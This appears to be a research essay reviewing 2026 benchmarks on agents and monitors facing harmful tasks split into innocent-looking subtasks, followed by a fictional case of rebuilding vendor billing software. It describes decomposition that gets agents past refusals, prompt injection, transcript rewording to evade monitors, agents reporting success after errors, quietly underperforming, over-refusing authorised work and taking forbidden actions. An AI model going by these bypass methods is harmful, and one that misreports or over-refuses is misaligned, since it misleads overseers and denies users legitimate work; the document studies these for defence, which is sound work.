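Two benchmarks published in 2026 measure how agents and monitors handle divided tasks. DecompBench gives tasks to agents and counts how many they refuse and how many they complete. The other gives monitors transcripts of agents' work and counts how many they flag. Both deal mainly with harms such as fraud and data theft, so their results apply only partly to rebuilding proprietary software.

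### The same task, whole and divided

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, June 2026) introduced DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in eight categories. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The rest cover data theft, destroying systems, unauthorised access, harassment, tricking people into giving away information, and sabotaging code. The agents work in a test environment that runs ordinary business software, including a code repository, a database, a file store and a chat service.

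Each agent received every task in two forms. In the first, a single prompt stated the whole harmful goal. In the second, the agent received a series of subtasks, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation before each subtask but left files, database entries and other changes in place until the task was over. This resembles a user opening a new session in the same folder for each request. The agent doesn't remember the earlier requests, but it may find their results if it looks.

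The researchers scored each task by checking the environment against a list of yes-or-no conditions, called checkpoints, such as whether a particular row now exists in a database. Fixed rules alone decided 74.9 percent of the checkpoints. A language model helped judge the rest, such as whether a forged document was believable, and it agreed with a human on 91 percent of a sample of 150. An agent counted as completing a task only if every checkpoint passed, and as refusing it if the agent explicitly declined the task or any of its subtasks.

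| Model | Refused whole | Refused divided | Completed whole | Completed divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

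Every model refused far less often when the task was divided. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B three times and the others once, so small differences between models mean little. The refusal rate per subtask is even lower, because an agent has about six chances to refuse each divided task. If refusals were independent, GPT-5-mini's refusal rate of 5.7 percent per divided task would mean a rate of about 1 percent per subtask.

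Most failures on divided tasks came from agents' mistakes. Refusals accounted for 2.8 to 32.1 percent of failures, depending on the model. Four of the seven models failed most often by misusing the software, for instance by sending a badly formed command. Other agents could not find the right table, ran out of steps, or misread a value from an earlier subtask. In one task, an agent misread a simulated colleague's reply and passed on the wrong value. Every later step used that value, and the agent reported success throughout.

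GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. The two larger models also refused more often, but refusals explain only part of the gap. Some of the overthinking could be caution. The benchmark counts only explicit refusals, so if an agent had doubts and quietly did less than it was told, its failure would be recorded as a lack of ability.

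The partial scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4 percent of the whole tasks, yet it passed 13.7 percent of the checkpoints. A much weaker model with its safety training removed refused nothing and passed only 5.9 percent. Perhaps the stronger agents did some of the work before declining, or perhaps an agent can pass some checkpoints without doing anything harmful. The share of fully completed tasks is therefore a better measure of harm.

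### Whether the agents should have refused

Refusing more often might have been wrong, even though a refusal rate of about 6 percent looks like a serious failure. The researchers showed all 1,522 subtasks, one at a time, to three safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each classifier rated about 97 percent of them harmless. Honest users send requests like these every day, so an agent that refused them would often be wrong to do so.

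The results show that an agent's refusals cannot be the only protection against divided misuse, but they don't show that the agents overlooked evidence. To show that, the researchers would have to record what evidence the agent could have found in the files during each session and check whether the agent noticed it.

DecompBench also describes no matching set of harmless projects, so it can't measure wrongful refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score. The scoring gives no credit to an agent that stops to ask who approved the work, or that finishes it and reports a doubt, although either may be the best response to a suspicious piece of software.

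Refusal rates also depend on how innocent the pieces look. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier collection of 365 tasks. The three models refused 7.4 to 24.4 percent of its divided tasks, compared with 1.8 to 6.2 percent in DecompBench. A provider therefore can't use a single benchmark to determine how often its model would refuse divided misuse in general.

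### One benchmark for two kinds of misuse

A monitor that reads more of the work might recognise the project when an agent can't recognise it from its own piece. To test this, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi collected about 6,200 transcripts for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). They combined divided tasks with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, but a provider's monitor has to deal with both.

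The benchmark builds on three earlier data sets. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) began with 110 handwritten tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, one task is to order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost one to a consulate. Chen and colleagues adapted AgentHarm's tasks in 2025 for DecomposedHarm, which has 582 harmful divided tasks and 583 harmless ones. The benchmark's prompt injection transcripts start from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a 2024 test of how well agents resist hidden instructions.

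DecomposedHarm contained only the user's messages. Pramod and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 model write the agent's replies and invent the results of its tool calls. They also made a harder version of the harmful transcripts by mixing in unrelated harmless requests, and another set in which the agent refuses partway through.

Each monitor gives a message a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent work. To compare monitors fairly, the researchers let each one flag at most 10 percent of the harmless transcripts and measured how much misuse it caught. The limit reflects the fact that a provider's staff can review only so many alarms.

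They rejected F1, a common score that combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are right, because that share depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in ordinary traffic. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of misuse and flags 10 percent of harmless transcripts. If half of all transcripts are harmful, about 90 percent of its alarms are right, but if one in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the same monitor's alarms are right.

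The benchmark also scores the timing of the first alarm, which earns credit only if it comes between the agent's first commitment to a harmful act and the step that achieves the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's staff at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends out stolen data at message 68. An alarm between messages 25 and 68 earns credit, while one at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

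### How the monitors did on divided tasks

The table gives results for four ways of using the same Gemma model as a monitor on divided tasks.

| What the monitor does | Misuse caught | First alarm timely |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the overall intention | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
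| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores those | 93% | 50% |

The monitors caught most of the misuse, but at least half of the first alarms were badly timed or missing. Nearly all the badly timed ones were early. Of the 21 clearly early alarms the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a forged document or searching for someone's login details. Two concerned acts that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. A person reviewing alarms might well want to know about the preparation, so the timing scores make the monitors look worse than they are.

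The timing scores are also too high because the researchers chose each threshold using the same transcripts they scored. When they set the thresholds on separate transcripts, the share of timely alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average, while the catch rate barely changed.

On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the agent's current action caught 99.7 percent, while the one that judged the overall intention did little better than chance, because the hidden instruction appeared in the transcript whether or not the agent obeyed it. A monitor for copied software could make a similar mistake if it reacted to the word "confidential" or a competitor's name anywhere in the session. It would then flag an agent that had found a suspicious file and properly left it alone.

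For most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged overall intention usually scored the refusal itself at least 8 out of 10, apparently because it took the agent's explanation as proof of the user's bad intent. The refusal has already prevented the harm, so the flag mostly uses up reviewers' time. If the agent refused by mistake, the flag could also put an honest user's account at risk.

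Other research that Pramod and colleagues cite suggests that giving a monitor more history may not help by itself, while a running record of suspicious signs can. In their own benchmark, however, reading the whole conversation made the monitor better at telling harmful divided tasks from harmless ones with all nine models they tested this on.

Monitoring every session doesn't necessarily require an expensive model. On the basic set of divided tasks, a 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 separated harmful from harmless transcripts well when it read the whole conversation. Two larger monitors produced between 38 and 113 times as much output when asked to reason at length before scoring, but one performed slightly better and the other slightly worse.

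False alarms are the more serious problem. A 10 percent limit on them is far too loose for most providers, but many monitors could not meet a stricter one. At 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and misuse type had no usable threshold. The monitors had given the highest possible score to too many harmless transcripts, so raising the threshold could not remove those false alarms.

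### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a provider monitors a million coding sessions and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, are part of improper copying. A monitor with an 80 percent catch rate flags 800 of these. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,000 sessions, it raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 800 of the 10,790 alarms, about 7 percent, are correct.

The share of alarms that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of sessions that are improper, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of proper sessions that the monitor flags). The table shows the results for different values of *p*, *c* and *f* with the same million sessions.

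| Improper sessions | Catch rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% | 950 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

Reducing false positives helps much more than catching a little more misuse. If 0.1 percent of sessions are improper and the monitor catches 80 percent of them, it can flag only about one proper session in 1,250 for half of its alarms to be right. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and if improper copying is rarer, fewer than half of the alarms would be right at the same false positive rate.

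Published results for monitors that compare accounts are not yet good enough to avoid this problem. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* tested one on traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8 percent of the divided cyberattacks and flagged 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations, which would mean 14,700 false alarms per million harmless conversations. At the same false-positive rate, the best monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 percent of the attacks. Misuse was about ten times as common in the test as in the example above, and the advantage of comparing accounts narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

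Comparing accounts helped as intended. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off as the conversation grew longer.

A provider can usually reduce false alarms by checking each flagged session a second time. If a second check kept 90 percent of the true alarms in the first example and dismissed 90 percent of the false ones, 720 true alarms and 999 false ones would remain, so about 42 percent of the remaining alarms would be true. But a second check helps only if it adds information. For rebuilt software, the missing fact is often whether the owner gave permission, and a reviewer will not find that in the same transcript the monitor read.

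The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much it would burden an honest user. Suspending every flagged account would be indefensible if 93 percent of the alarms were false. Having the agent ask where the material came from would be a minor inconvenience to honest users. A dishonest user can lie, but the answer is recorded, and the agent can compare it with the files.

### What the tests leave out

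Neither benchmark tests the case where the pieces are hardest to connect. DecompBench keeps the same environment across subtasks, so it does not cover a user who opens a separate folder for each piece or sends the pieces to different providers. The unified benchmark gives the monitor each divided task as a single transcript, so it does not test work spread across sessions, which its paper calls "the natural next scope".

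The unified benchmark also consists of fixed transcripts that one model wrote, so it can't show how a determined user would respond to being caught. When the researchers had a model reword transcripts to escape detection, it succeeded on at most 5 of 40 in any test. But the model could not change what the agent had done, whereas a real user could change the agent's actions by making different requests. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 transcripts in which the agent tried to avoid detection. A monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

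DecompBench has no category for intellectual property. The closest is data theft, which can include stealing source code, but stealing code is different from rebuilding a program. The unified benchmark may include some copyright tasks through DecomposedHarm, which adapted tasks from AgentHarm. One of AgentHarm's 11 categories is copyright, with ten basic tasks, but Pramod and colleagues do not say whether any of these were adapted.

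Even if some were, they would not test the difficult cases, because Andriushchenko and colleagues made all their harmful tasks "explicitly malicious" and left out requests that could be either innocent or harmful. Explicitly malicious tasks are much easier to label. For example, falsifying an audit record to hide a security breach is wrong whichever company owns the database, and a simple rule can check whether the false record is there.

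A rebuilt program can't be checked this way, because lawful and unlawful rebuilds can have identical files. Whether a rebuild is lawful depends on where the tests came from, what the owner permitted and sometimes which country's law applies. Whoever writes the benchmark has to supply those facts, and some combinations will have no settled answer.

Computer security has a similar difficulty because the same attack can be a crime or an authorised exercise. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* treated one group of practice hacking tasks as forbidden, while making clear that agents need not refuse such tasks in real life. That was a sensible way to measure detection, but a similar rule against imitating any named software product would count Cloudflare's lawful substitute for Next.js as misuse and reward monitors for flagging it.

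Labels can be uncertain even when the wrongdoing is more obvious. Claude Opus 5 read the 1,164 harmful divided transcripts in the unified benchmark to find the first harmful act in each, and found none in 105. When an OpenAI model repeated this on 40 transcripts, the two models chose the same message in only 27. They disagreed mainly about whether a particular act was harmful, not when it happened.

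Timing would be even harder to label for copied software. If one session paraphrases stolen code and a second implements the result, the first harmful act happens before the second session begins. The second session's transcript may contain nothing that an agent or monitor could reasonably have flagged. Labeling only the whole project as unlawful would count the second agent's ordinary work as a failure, so the test also has to record what evidence each session contained.

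## A worked case: one billing program divided among five sessions

The small project below sets out what each of five sessions could have known. It is fictional, and so are its probabilities and costs.

A water company has used one vendor's billing program for twelve years and wants to replace it. A developer there gives the work to a coding agent in five sessions.

1. Record: the agent runs the vendor's program on 560 sample accounts and saves each bill as a test.
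2. Describe: it works out the layout of the program's customer files and writes a description.
3. Implement: it writes new code until the tests pass.
4. Build screens: it makes the forms that the billing clerks will use.
5. Tidy: it deletes unused files, cleans up the comments and prepares the repository for delivery.

The company's licence allows it to run the program and use the output to move its data and billing rules to a replacement. Before the third session, the developer adds 40 test files that show how the program estimates a bill when a meter reading is missing. In version A, the vendor supplied these files under the licence to help with the move. In version B, a former employee of the vendor made them from the vendor's confidential source code, so using them would probably be misuse of a trade secret. Everything else about the two projects can be identical.

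### What each session can see

| Session | What the agent sees in both versions | Clues that are much likelier in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The vendor's program, with the licence beside it | None |
| Describe | Sample customer files | None |
| Implement | All 600 tests and the file description | A notice in some of the 40 files that marks them as the vendor's confidential material |
| Build screens | A list of fields and a sketch | None |
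| Tidy | The whole repository and its history | The same notice, unless someone has removed it; a request to hide where the 40 files came from |

Only the first session can read the licence, and it has no reason for doubt. If it noted where the licence is and what the licence allows, the third session, which may have a reason for doubt, could at least check whether the licence covers files from the vendor. The fourth session has no reason for doubt in either version and should build the screens.

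### From 2 percent to 80 percent

Suppose 2 percent of projects like this one are improper. Then out of 10,000 such projects, 9,800 match version A and 200 match version B. A bare request to make the tests pass is equally likely in either version, so an agent that has seen only the request should still estimate a 2 percent chance that the project is improper.

The confidentiality notice is stronger evidence. Suppose it appears in 40 percent of version B projects and in 2 percent of version A projects, where the vendor forgot to remove an internal notice from files prepared for a customer. The notice is 20 times as likely in version B. It appears in 80 improper projects and 196 proper ones, so only 29 percent of the 276 projects with the notice are improper, and most users whose files contain it have done nothing wrong.

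In the fifth session, the developer asks the agent to remove every sign of where the 40 files came from, including from the version history. Assume that 30 percent of version B users ask for this and 3 percent of version A users, who may just want to keep a supplier's name out of their product. Then 24 of the 80 improper projects with a notice also include the request, and so do about 6 of the 196 proper ones. The chance that the project is improper is now 24 in 30, or 80 percent.

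The calculation is shorter using odds. A chance *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), and each clue multiplies the odds by how many times more likely it is in version B. The odds start at 2 to 98, and multiplying by 20 and then by 10 gives about 4 to 1.

Multiplying like this assumes that the two clues are independent within each version, meaning that users who have the notice in their files are no more likely than others to make the request. That may be wrong, because an honest company that finds a vendor's notice in its files has an ordinary reason to want it removed before delivery. If the request is only three times as likely in version B once the notice is present, the chance rises to 55 percent instead of 80.

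The starting figure matters too, and nobody has measured it.

| Improper projects at the start | After the notice | After the request to hide, without the notice | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 29% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 51% | 34% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 53% | 96% |

The third column shows how splitting the work can change an agent's estimate. If someone deletes the notices after the third session, the agent in the fifth sees only the request and should estimate 17 percent. If the agent in the third session left a note about what it found, the agent in the fifth should estimate 80 percent.

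All this assumes that the agent reads the notice. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave 11 models design jobs and a folder of 200 photographs, half in the public domain and half under copyright. The agents could tell them apart only by opening each photograph's metadata. When the request didn't mention copyright, the models used a protected photograph in 38 to 50 percent of runs, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. The researchers examined 100 of the failures. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it read the metadata but used the photograph anyway, either because it lost track after inspecting many files or assumed the user had already secured the rights to everything in the project folder.

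For a user's own code, that last assumption is usually right. In version A it is right about all 40 files. But an agent should check before making it, and a short instruction helps a lot. When Hui and colleagues told the models to respect intellectual property, the failure rate fell to between 10 and 25 percent. People did about as badly as the better models without the instruction, but almost never failed with it.

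### When to refuse and when to ask

Weighing the harm from dishonest users against the benefit to honest ones, as Anthropic's constitution suggests, also gives a threshold for refusing. If *R* is the cost of a wrongful refusal and *H* the cost of wrongful help, refusing has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

If wrongful help does three times as much harm as wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent. It is 50 percent if the two do equal harm, and 10 percent if wrongful help does nine times as much. The threshold can also differ between sessions of one project. The screens in the fourth session contain none of the vendor's secrets, so helping with them does less harm even in version B. If that harm were a tenth of the amount assumed in the 25 percent case, the threshold for that session would be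 1 / (1 + 0.3), or 77 percent.

With the notice alone, the estimate is 29 percent, just over the 25 percent threshold. If a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.71 for refusing and 0.87 for helping. Neither is a good choice, so it makes sense to look for more information.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for deciding whether to ask the user a question. The agent estimates how well it would do on average after hearing the answer, subtracts how well it would do by acting now, and asks only if the difference outweighs the burden on the user. The formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. The tests involved guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, with a simulated user who had no reason to lie.

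Some users will lie. Suppose that 90 percent of honest users can explain convincingly where the 40 files came from, and that 30 percent of dishonest users can invent an equally convincing explanation. A convincing explanation then raises the agent's estimate of the probability that the user is honest, and an unconvincing one lowers it. The agent helps or refuses based on the new estimate.

| Chance of impropriety | Cost of helping | Cost of refusing | Cost of asking first | Saved by asking |
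|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 29% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Asking the question is most useful when the agent's estimate is at the threshold between helping and refusing. At 2 percent it has no benefit, because even an evasive answer would raise the estimate only to about 12 percent and the agent would help anyway. At 80 percent, a convincing explanation would lower the estimate only to 57 percent, and the agent would still refuse. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) likewise finds that a question has no information value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its actions. If each question is a tenth as bad for the user as a wrongful refusal, asking is worthwhile when the estimate is between about 9 and 44 percent.

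Above that range, the agent needs an answer that is harder to fake. Suppose 90 percent of honest users could produce a letter from the vendor and 2 percent of dishonest users could forge one. A letter would then lower the estimate from 80 percent to 8 percent, so the agent in the fifth session should ask for a letter instead of an explanation.

An agent can't calculate any of these figures precisely and shouldn't have to. Its policy can still be to help without asking questions when it has no specific evidence, to ask when it has one real clue, and to require proof when several clues support the same conclusion.

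### Four policies applied to both versions

We can compare four policies on the same 10,000 projects. Each policy gets 1 penalty point for each wrongful refusal, 3 for each improper project that gets help, and 0.1 for each question.

- Judge each request alone: the agent ignores the files. Even the request to hide the files' origin leaves it at 17 percent, so it always helps.
- Infer from visible context: the agent refuses in the third session if it finds the notice.
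- Ask about provenance: it asks where the files came from if it finds the notice, and refuses if the answer is unconvincing.
- Leave it to the provider: the agent always helps, and a monitor that reads all five sessions stops the project if it finds both the notice and the request to hide.

| Policy | Version A projects refused | Version B projects helped | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
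| Judge each request alone | 0 | 200 | 0 | 600 |
| Infer from visible context | 196 | 120 | 0 | 556 |
| Ask about provenance | 20 | 144 | 276 | 479 |
| Leave it to the provider | 6 | 176 | 0 | 534 |

Asking has the lowest total, though not by a wide margin. The notice never appears in 120 of the 200 improper projects, and all four policies help with those, which adds 360 to the total in every row. This help harms the vendor, but it isn't wrongful, since the agent had no reasonable way to recognise the infringement. Asking every user where their tests came from would not prevent this harm, because in projects with no notice the answers would not change what the agent did. It would also add 9,724 questions, raising the total to about 1,450.

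Inferring from context is worse for honest users than the total suggests, because the 196 companies refused include every honest one with a notice in its files. Real models also refuse legitimate work even when they have the relevant facts. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of office tasks. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's text is the same in both tasks, but a label identifies its author as a verified colleague in one and an unverified outsider in the other. Even with such labels and a list of what the user may do, the models failed to carry out 37 percent of the authorised requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive. An agent with that habit would refuse the water company because of the word "confidential", even with the vendor's letter in the folder.

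Asking works only if agents do it well, and so far they rarely have. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each task and let agents ask a simulated colleague. With all the facts and three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69 percent of the software tasks. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 9 percent. Only about a quarter of its questions concerned a missing fact, and those covered about a third of the missing facts. The researchers improved a smaller model's questions through training, so developers can teach this skill.

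It is less clear how often agents ask for clarification in ordinary use. TechRadar reports Anthropic's finding that Claude pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it. But *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected sessions that developers chose to publish, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3 percent). The results may differ because the two sources cover different kinds of users.

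If the agent asks the water company about its licence, it also has to believe a good answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from students defending computer networks in an official competition. Models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts in which the student mentioned being authorised, against 11.6 percent of the rest. Removing the mention from those same prompts lowered refusals to 13.7 percent, so the gap was not simply due to riskier requests. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better. If they don't, the company's answer could itself lead the agent to refuse.

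*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a missing fact at different points in a task. Facts about the goal lost nearly all their value after the first 10 percent of the work, while facts about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. The origin of a test file is a fact about an input, but the agent should still ask about it as soon as it sees the notice. If it first writes the estimation code from the files and then learns that they contain the vendor's secret, it has to throw that code away, and the session has still read the secret.

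The provider's monitor sees the notice and the request together, even if nobody left a note. But by the fifth session the new program already exists, so stopping the project then prevents less harm than the table assumes. The provider also could not settle whether the finished code was derived from the vendor's by comparing the two. *Launder-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on a mix of programs that agents had rewritten from existing code and independent programs of the same kind. The detectors found some resemblance to the original, but rarely enough to establish where the code came from. A lack of resemblance does not prove that the code is independent either, according to *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026). In version B the secret is a method, which new code could use without resembling the old code at all.

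### Responses between helping and refusing

An agent can usually do part of a task instead of refusing all of it. In the third session, it could set aside the 40 doubtful files and carry on with the 560 bills that the first session recorded. Suppose that the loss to an honest user is only 0.2, because most of the work continues, and that this precaution prevents the harm in version B. Replacing 1 with 0.2 in the threshold formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 3), or about 6 percent. The agent can therefore take this precaution on much weaker evidence than a refusal would require. It should still ask about the files, because an honest company will want them back.

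| Response | When it fits the billing case | What to record for later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Sessions one, two and four; session three if there is no notice | Where the material came from, as far as the session knows |
| Ask | Session three finds the notice | The file, the wording of the notice, the question and the answer |
| Work only from clean material | The user hasn't answered yet or doesn't know | Which files the agent set aside and which it had already opened |
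| Decline the step | The user admits where the files came from, or wants session five to hide it and can't show permission | What the agent declined, on what evidence, and what would change its answer |

The agent should ask for facts that the developer is likely to know. It could say, "Some of the files in the estimates folder are marked as the vendor's confidential material. Who gave them to you, and is there a letter or contract that covers them?"

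Working only from clean material needs precise rules, and *ProgramBench* (2026) offers a model. It asks agents to rebuild a program using only the running program and its documentation. Even if they recognise the program, they may not search the internet for its source code, read copies downloaded by a package manager, or wrap the original program in new code. The water company's developer could adapt these rules by naming the folders the agent may read. If the third session has already read the 40 files, a new session should write the estimation code.

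Naming folders also prevents accidents. In a case from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent checking the status of one person's loan application ran a broad text search and came across another applicant's immigration status, in a file whose ordinary name didn't indicate sensitive contents. A session that searches a whole disk for examples of bills could find the vendor's source code in the same way.

Warnings often weaken when one agent passes them to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, had one agent correctly identify a missing approval, then passed its finding on through summaries and plans. The approval often still appeared in the text, but as a formality to deal with later. Agents given these weakened notes took the forbidden action in 85 percent of runs. None did when the researchers restored four facts to the notes: that the work must stop, what was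 missing, who could supply it, and what the next agent could do in the meantime.

The third session's note could read: "Do not use the 40 files in the estimates folder. Several carry the vendor's confidentiality notice, and there is no proof that the vendor supplied them. The legal department can settle this. Until then, use the 560 recorded bills."

Every approval recorded as missing in that study really was missing, so the study did not test notes that pass on a mistaken refusal, as may have happened with the Conflict Simulations wargames. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found a related danger. After 20 examples of refusals in their context, two Llama models wrongly refused 13 to 15 percent of ordinary tasks, up from less than 1 percent. One of the Qwen models stayed below 1 percent, so the effect varies considerably between models. Notes should therefore apply only to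 particular files and include what would lift the restriction.

The note also needs to be where later sessions will find it, such as in a file of instructions for coding agents. One in four popular, active GitHub projects already has such a file in its main folder, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). Within a long session, the harness should keep the restriction out of the text it summarises, because *Governance Decay* (2026) found that agents broke rules they had previously followed once a summary dropped them. Keeping the rules in place took about 47 tokens (roughly 35 words) and brought violations back to zero, although the method failed under some harder tests.

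### Turning the case into a test set

Several recent benchmarks use matched pairs, in which one detail changes and the right response changes with it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs. An agent gets a pair right only if it acts in the first half and holds back in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got 59.5 percent of the pairs right.

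The billing case can vary in three ways. The vendor either did or did not permit the use of the 40 files. There can be no visible evidence, only the notice, or both the notice and the request to hide. The work can take place in one session, in five sessions that share notes, or in five without notes. That gives 18 combinations, from which a designer can build pairs such as these.

| What changes | First half | Second half | Right responses |
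|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Notice, with a letter from the vendor supplying the files | Notice, with a letter from the vendor demanding them back | Proceed; decline to use the files |
| Visible evidence | No notice | Notice, but no letter | Proceed; ask |
| Splitting | Notice and request to hide in one session | The same clues in sessions three and five, with notes | Require proof before hiding anything, in both |

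Permission can affect the right response only if the agent can see it or ask about it. With no notice, no letter and no request to hide, versions A and B look identical to the agent, and it should proceed in both. The designer, who knows whether permission exists, can still measure how much harm remains when every session behaves well.

The test also needs a simulated user who knows the hidden facts but reveals them only when asked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included such a user in its 286 tasks. Agents that consulted this user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. More careful agents may ask more, so this doesn't show that asking caused the lower rate. Running each billing session with and without the ability to ask would test that. Some simulated users should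 also lie, because an agent that believes every answer would otherwise get full marks.

Four scores cover the main ways to fail.

1. Wrongful help: the share of sessions with clear evidence in which the agent used the files without resolving the doubt.
2. Wrongful refusal: the share of sessions in which the agent declined work that it should have done.
3. Needless questions: the share of questions whose answer was already in the folder or could not have changed the right response.
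4. Consistency: how often the agent responds in the same way when the designer repeats an identical session, and when the same evidence arrives in a different number of sessions.

The first two scores should depend on what the agent did to the files. Liu and colleagues found that some agents took an irreversible step and only then said they could not proceed. An agent that copies the vendor's method into the new code and then adds a warning has still given wrongful help.

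The third score prevents an agent from doing well by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues use Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers 80 percent of the gaps scores 14.5 percent if only 8 percent of its questions are relevant. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) goes further by calculating how much each missing fact could change the best decision. In the billing case, that decision could depend on the origin of the 40 files, but not on the name of the developer's manager.

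Consistency needs its own score because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5 to 12 percent of prompts switched between refusal and compliance on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and 12 to 24 percent switched at a common, more random setting. Splitting a project makes this worse for honest users. If each of the five sessions has an independent 10 percent chance of a wrongful refusal, 41 percent of lawful projects will have at least one. A dishonest user who is refused can open another session and try again.

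One billing program is too small a test. If an agent wrongly refuses 5 of 100 sessions, its true rate of wrongful refusal could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent, so a designer who wants to compare two models needs several hundred sessions based on different kinds of software. The notices should vary too, because *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) found that copyright notices made 9 of 12 models that read images and text only somewhat more careful, and that detailed notices helped. The designer should also write the "vendor's" programs from scratch and keep them unpublished, so that the origin of every file is known, no real company's secrets are at risk, and no model can have learned the code in training.
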